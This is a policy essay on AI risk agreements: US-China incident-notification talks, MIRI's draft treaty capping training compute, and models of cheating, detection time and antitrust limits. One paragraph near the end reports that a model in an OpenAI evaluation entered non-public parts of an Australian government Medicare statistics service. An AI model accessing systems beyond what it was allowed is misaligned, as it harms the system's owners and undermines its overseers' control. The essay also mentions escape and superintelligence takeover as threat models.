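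Governments have already lost some of the time they had for ordinary cyber defense. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open-weight models, the ones whose arrival ends the buffer.

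Feeling secure can also make a government treat the problem as less urgent. A government that hears of 10,000 newly discovered flaws may assume somebody has fixed them. It may also cut the budget for negotiations or safety research once its own networks look strong. If it expects to survive an accident, it may take more risks.

A lack of disasters can have the same effect. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe followed, some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They may have been right, but safeguards and early repairs could also have helped prevent a catastrophe. A year without one is weak evidence either way, because its probability is 98% if the yearly risk is 2% and 99% if the risk is 1%.

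## What agreements among rivals add and where they fall short

Better defenses at home help most if rivals become more careful during the extra time those defenses provide. Unlike defenses, an agreement can get another country to test a model before releasing it, give warning on the day a system escapes, or feel less hurried, because each side accepts a burden in return for the other's.

### Four kinds of agreement

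Agreements range from a promise to call each other when something goes wrong to a ban on building the most advanced systems. The table ranks them by how demanding they are.

| Agreement | What each side accepts | What it can change | What the other side needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Reporting an escape or an unintended attack | How soon others can respond | Very little, though silence is hard to detect |
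| Shared testing practice | Running agreed tests before release | Errors about how dangerous a model is | Honest test results |
| Limits on particular uses | Keeping AI out of some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons | One route to disaster | Software inside secret military systems |
| Limits on development | Not training systems above an agreed level | The race itself | Chips, data centres and research |

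A government that agrees to notify its rivals of AI incidents gives up nothing until one of its own systems causes trouble. Officials then have to admit an embarrassing failure, and may reveal what their models can do. But the notice lets the victim respond sooner. Hugging Face waited nine days to learn who had attacked it, even though the developer was an American company willing to cooperate. A warning could also keep an accident from becoming a conflict. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University fears a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

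Shared testing helps most when a rival has underestimated a danger. It can also make competitors less reckless if the tests set a minimum level of safety for everyone. In the first example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader is 0.2 ahead and the chance of disaster is 60%. If both teams agree to at least 80% safety, that chance falls to 20%, and expected value rises from 0.4 to 0.8 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the follower.

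But the follower could secretly cut its safety to just under 60% and win, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it. Let q be the chance that the leader catches the follower in time. If the follower then loses the race and also pays a penalty of 0.2, it ends up with 0.2. Cheating is worth:

0.6(1 − q) + 0.2q

This is less than 0.4, the value of keeping the agreement, only if q, the chance of detection, is above one half. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to one third.

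Limits on particular uses are easiest to agree on when neither side much wants the forbidden use. Limits on development do the most to remove the reason to hurry, but they require each side to give up something it values and to let a rival check that it has complied.

### The American and Chinese record

An account from Fudan University traces the talks between the US and Chinese governments to a meeting of their presidents in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not list forbidden software or set up inspections. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He would like the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

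Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until Donald Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. The first exchange took place about four months later, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

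On September 20, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. In their almost identical statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress in *Before the first AI crisis*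 that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Two months later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent also expected to discuss tests before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

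Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. In 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the planned November talks, a person close to the Chinese negotiators says a lack of time in September pushed the specific questions to November. The commentary calls on the governments to decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly they must report it, which facts they must share and what happens if one of them stays silent.

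Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, but opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

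The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. A single drone strike might fall under the first but not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general, but no military commitment.

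It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month, and neither government seems to have publicly confirmed it since. Abiri considers the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

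Even willing governments may find such talks hard to run. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because the Geneva meeting stalled. They prefer a modest exchange of good practice to anything resembling an arms-control treaty.

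So far the US and Chinese governments have promised to talk, to warn each other and to keep people involved in some military decisions. They have not agreed on common tests or on any limit to development. Their channel also would not necessarily help a third country. For example, a hotline between them would not have warned Australia about an incident in June 2026. OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics.

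### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a far more demanding agreement, a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. People could keep using existing AI systems that the coalition considered safe.

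The draft's main limit is on the total number of calculations in a training run. It bans new runs above 10^24 calculations and requires monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so the ceiling is roughly three times as high. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25, about twenty times the ceiling.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. A rough calculation suggests why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need five years to reach the ceiling, but 320 could reach it in three months. A few hundred chips fit in one large room, so satellites might never find them. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most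 advanced ones.

The limits also depend on what researchers discover. If better methods tripled what developers could get from the same amount of computing every year, then after three years a run at the ceiling would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing, enough to match GPT-4. The draft therefore lets the coalition lower its limits, and bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help to enforce this ban, but it seems much harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre.

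Members could first respond to violators with trade restrictions and sanctions. If those failed, the draft would allow them to sabotage a dangerous project or, in the extreme case, attack it, even in a country that had never joined. Its advantage over deterrence by sabotage alone is that governments would agree in advance on inspections and on what is forbidden, but it would not make attacking a nuclear power much safer.

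Scher and colleagues believed their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they conceded that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. AI has advanced a great deal in the year since, so governments would now have to check whether the limits are still low enough. The treaty would also delay the benefits of better models and restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think premature superintelligence could kill everyone.

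### Countries that stay outside

An agreement binds only its members. In the earlier example, five states each have a 5% yearly chance of a reckless deployment. Suppose an agreement cuts each member's risk to 0.5%.

| Who joins | Outsider's yearly risk | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 23% |
| Four states | 5% | 7% |
| Four states | 20% | 22% |
| All five states | – | 2.5% |

If the outsider behaves as before, the four members have greatly reduced the total risk, though most of what remains now comes from one country. But the outsider might see their restraint as its chance to win. If it rushes and its own risk rises to 20%, it cancels almost all of that reduction, because one incautious project is enough to create a danger such as a misaligned superintelligence.

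An agreement binds only its members, but they can try to draw in other countries by making it less attractive to stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. An AI agreement could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, which most countries cannot make themselves. Such pressure does not always work. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a nuclear bomb.

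Some AI projects could be hard to bring into an agreement. A criminal group will not sign one, and a new treaty would come too late for the open-weight models already in circulation. Members would still need defenses against both.

### Catching a violation in time

A party may also join an agreement and then break it. Its breakout time is the time it would need to build a dangerous system after starting to cheat. For the agreement to protect the others, they have to discover the violation and stop it before then:

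detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose, hypothetically, that detection takes five months and an effective response takes another four. The response would be complete after nine months, which is in time if breakout takes twelve months but too late if it takes eight.

Home defenses can extend the deadline for a response. If a country could survive two months of attacks by the finished system without intolerable losses, the deadline would move from eight months to ten, so a response after nine months would still be in time.

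| Detection | Response | Breakout | Extra months that defenses make survivable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 months | 12 months | 0 | Works, with three months to spare |
| 5 months | 4 months | 8 months | 0 | Fails by one month |
| 5 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2 | Works, with one month to spare |
| 5 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 | Fails by one month |

Perhaps the best reason to build defenses, even for people who consider agreements essential, is that a defense that could never hold off a dangerous system for good may still make an imperfect agreement workable by giving the other parties time to respond to a cheater. The defense would have to protect against the system the cheater builds, and the response would have to work after that system exists. If a superintelligence could disable its opponents on the first day, they would have no time to respond.

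Nobody knows the detection time in advance. Suppose each month's inspections have an independent 30% chance of revealing the violation. The chance of catching it within n months is then 1 − 0.7^n. With a response time of four months and a breakout time of twelve, inspectors have seven months to find the violation and a 92% chance of doing so. With a breakout time of eight, they have only three months and a 66% chance. If the other parties can survive for two months after breakout, inspectors have five months and the chance rises to 83%.

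Governments can work on every part of the condition. More frequent inspections shorten detection time. Agreeing on sanctions beforehand shortens response time, because members do not first have to argue about what to do. Limits on chip stocks lengthen breakout time, because a cheater has to acquire more chips before it can train anything dangerous. Faster AI research shortens breakout time. If AI systems can do a year of research in a month, inspections that were once frequent enough may come too late.

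### When defenses undermine restraint

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 addressed a case where defenses made restraint harder. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to strike back after a surprise nuclear attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an attack would destroy 800. The remaining 200 are enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker builds defenses that can stop 180, only 20 would get through, and its leaders might think they could survive a war.

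The obvious response for a country facing those defenses is to build more warheads. It may also plan to fire earlier in a crisis, before it loses them. The defenses would then speed up the arms race and make war more likely. This reasoning did not seem natural to everyone. When American leaders proposed limits on defenses in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defense was moral and attack immoral.

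Both governments eventually accepted the argument. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defenses against smaller nuclear powers.

Hospital backups and clean air do not threaten anyone in this way, because they neither help a country win a race nor hide what it is building. But a fortified or secret data centre makes it harder for others to respond to a violation. In the example above, if fortifications raised the response time from four months to eight, detection and response together would take thirteen months, and the agreement would fail even with a breakout time of twelve months. An agreement might therefore have to protect some defenses and restrict others.

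A developer has to protect its models from theft by criminals and foreign spies, but the same security measures can keep out inspectors. Members of an agreement could require strong security and still give inspectors access. This would be harder at a military site, where inspectors might see things unrelated to AI.

### Reasons for distrust

Critics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, as a warning. The treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation only in 1992.

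The Soviet Union also cheated on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. A radar that takes years to build is much easier to detect than a pathogen in a laboratory. In AI, a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide, but a new training method is not. The risk of cheating is therefore a good reason to doubt bans on research, but a weaker one to doubt limits on very large training runs.

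Another fear is that governments will use safety talks to win something else. Asia Times quotes a Chinese commentator, Chen, who argues that the United States will not compromise on what China really wants, such as access to technology and looser export controls. He thinks Washington wants political credit while giving up little, and global rules that suit its own interests. Americans may suspect that China will ask for chips in return for safety promises. The Shenzhen meeting did little to calm either fear, because it took place amid a new dispute over American chip restrictions, which the Commerce Department had tightened three days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

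MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks. This seems workable for an agreement to warn each other of incidents, because both countries gain from a warning and neither has to give anything up. Leaving export controls out would be impossible for a treaty that limits development, since such a treaty is largely about who may own chips and how they may use them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that China would not accept being a passive party to rules that the United States had written alone.

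Talks can also be useful without producing an agreement. Former American officials in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) value them as a source of information about China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity, which may make both sides careful about what they reveal.

The leading country has more to lose from limits on development. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

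The United States could keep its lead in AI under an agreement to slow development, but would lose it under an agreement to stop at a fixed ceiling. Suppose the leader's AI scores 100 points, its rival's scores 94, and each gains a point a month. If both agree to stop at 100, the rival catches up after six months. If both agree to halve their speed, the gap stays at six points, and the rival needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. A slowdown would be harder to verify, however, because inspectors can see chips more easily than they can measure progress.

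Some critics worry more about the body that would enforce an agreement than about China. That body would need to know where advanced chips are and what people do with them, and under MIRI's draft its members could authorise sabotage. A government could use such powers to spy on companies or suppress foreign competitors. Cai argues that global AI governance should include developing countries and not be a closed club run by a few technological powers.

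This objection is serious, but the alternative may not spread power more widely, because the winners of a race to superintelligence could hold far more power than any inspector. A ban that applies to everyone leaves no one with a superintelligence, but an exception for the members' security agencies would give a small group what the treaty denies to others. Courts, limited terms for officials and a narrow list of what inspectors may record would reduce the danger without removing it.

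### Agreements among companies

A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so they could in principle agree on restraint much faster than governments. But in the United States, an antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release products more slowly comes close to the standard example of such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

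On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Under American law, similar behaviour alone does not prove an agreement, because competitors may reach the same decision separately. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, as many employees did in *Pacing the Frontier*. Conditional offers may be more legally vulnerable. A company that announces it will slow down if its competitors do is trying to solve the problem of trust, but a plaintiff could call the announcement an invitation to collude.

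Industry leaders disagree about how much antitrust law prevents companies from cooperating on safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

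The legal risk probably differs between kinds of agreement. Companies that exchange warnings about escaped agents or compare methods for testing models do not have to restrict what they sell. Agreeing on a release date or a ceiling on training would be much riskier. A government could remove most of this legal risk by setting the limit itself, and could then punish companies that exceeded it.

Foreign developers and new companies could still stay out of a private agreement. If four leading companies delayed their next models for a year, an outsider four months behind them could spend eight months in front. The companies could avoid this by pausing for no longer than their lead, which may be only a few months.
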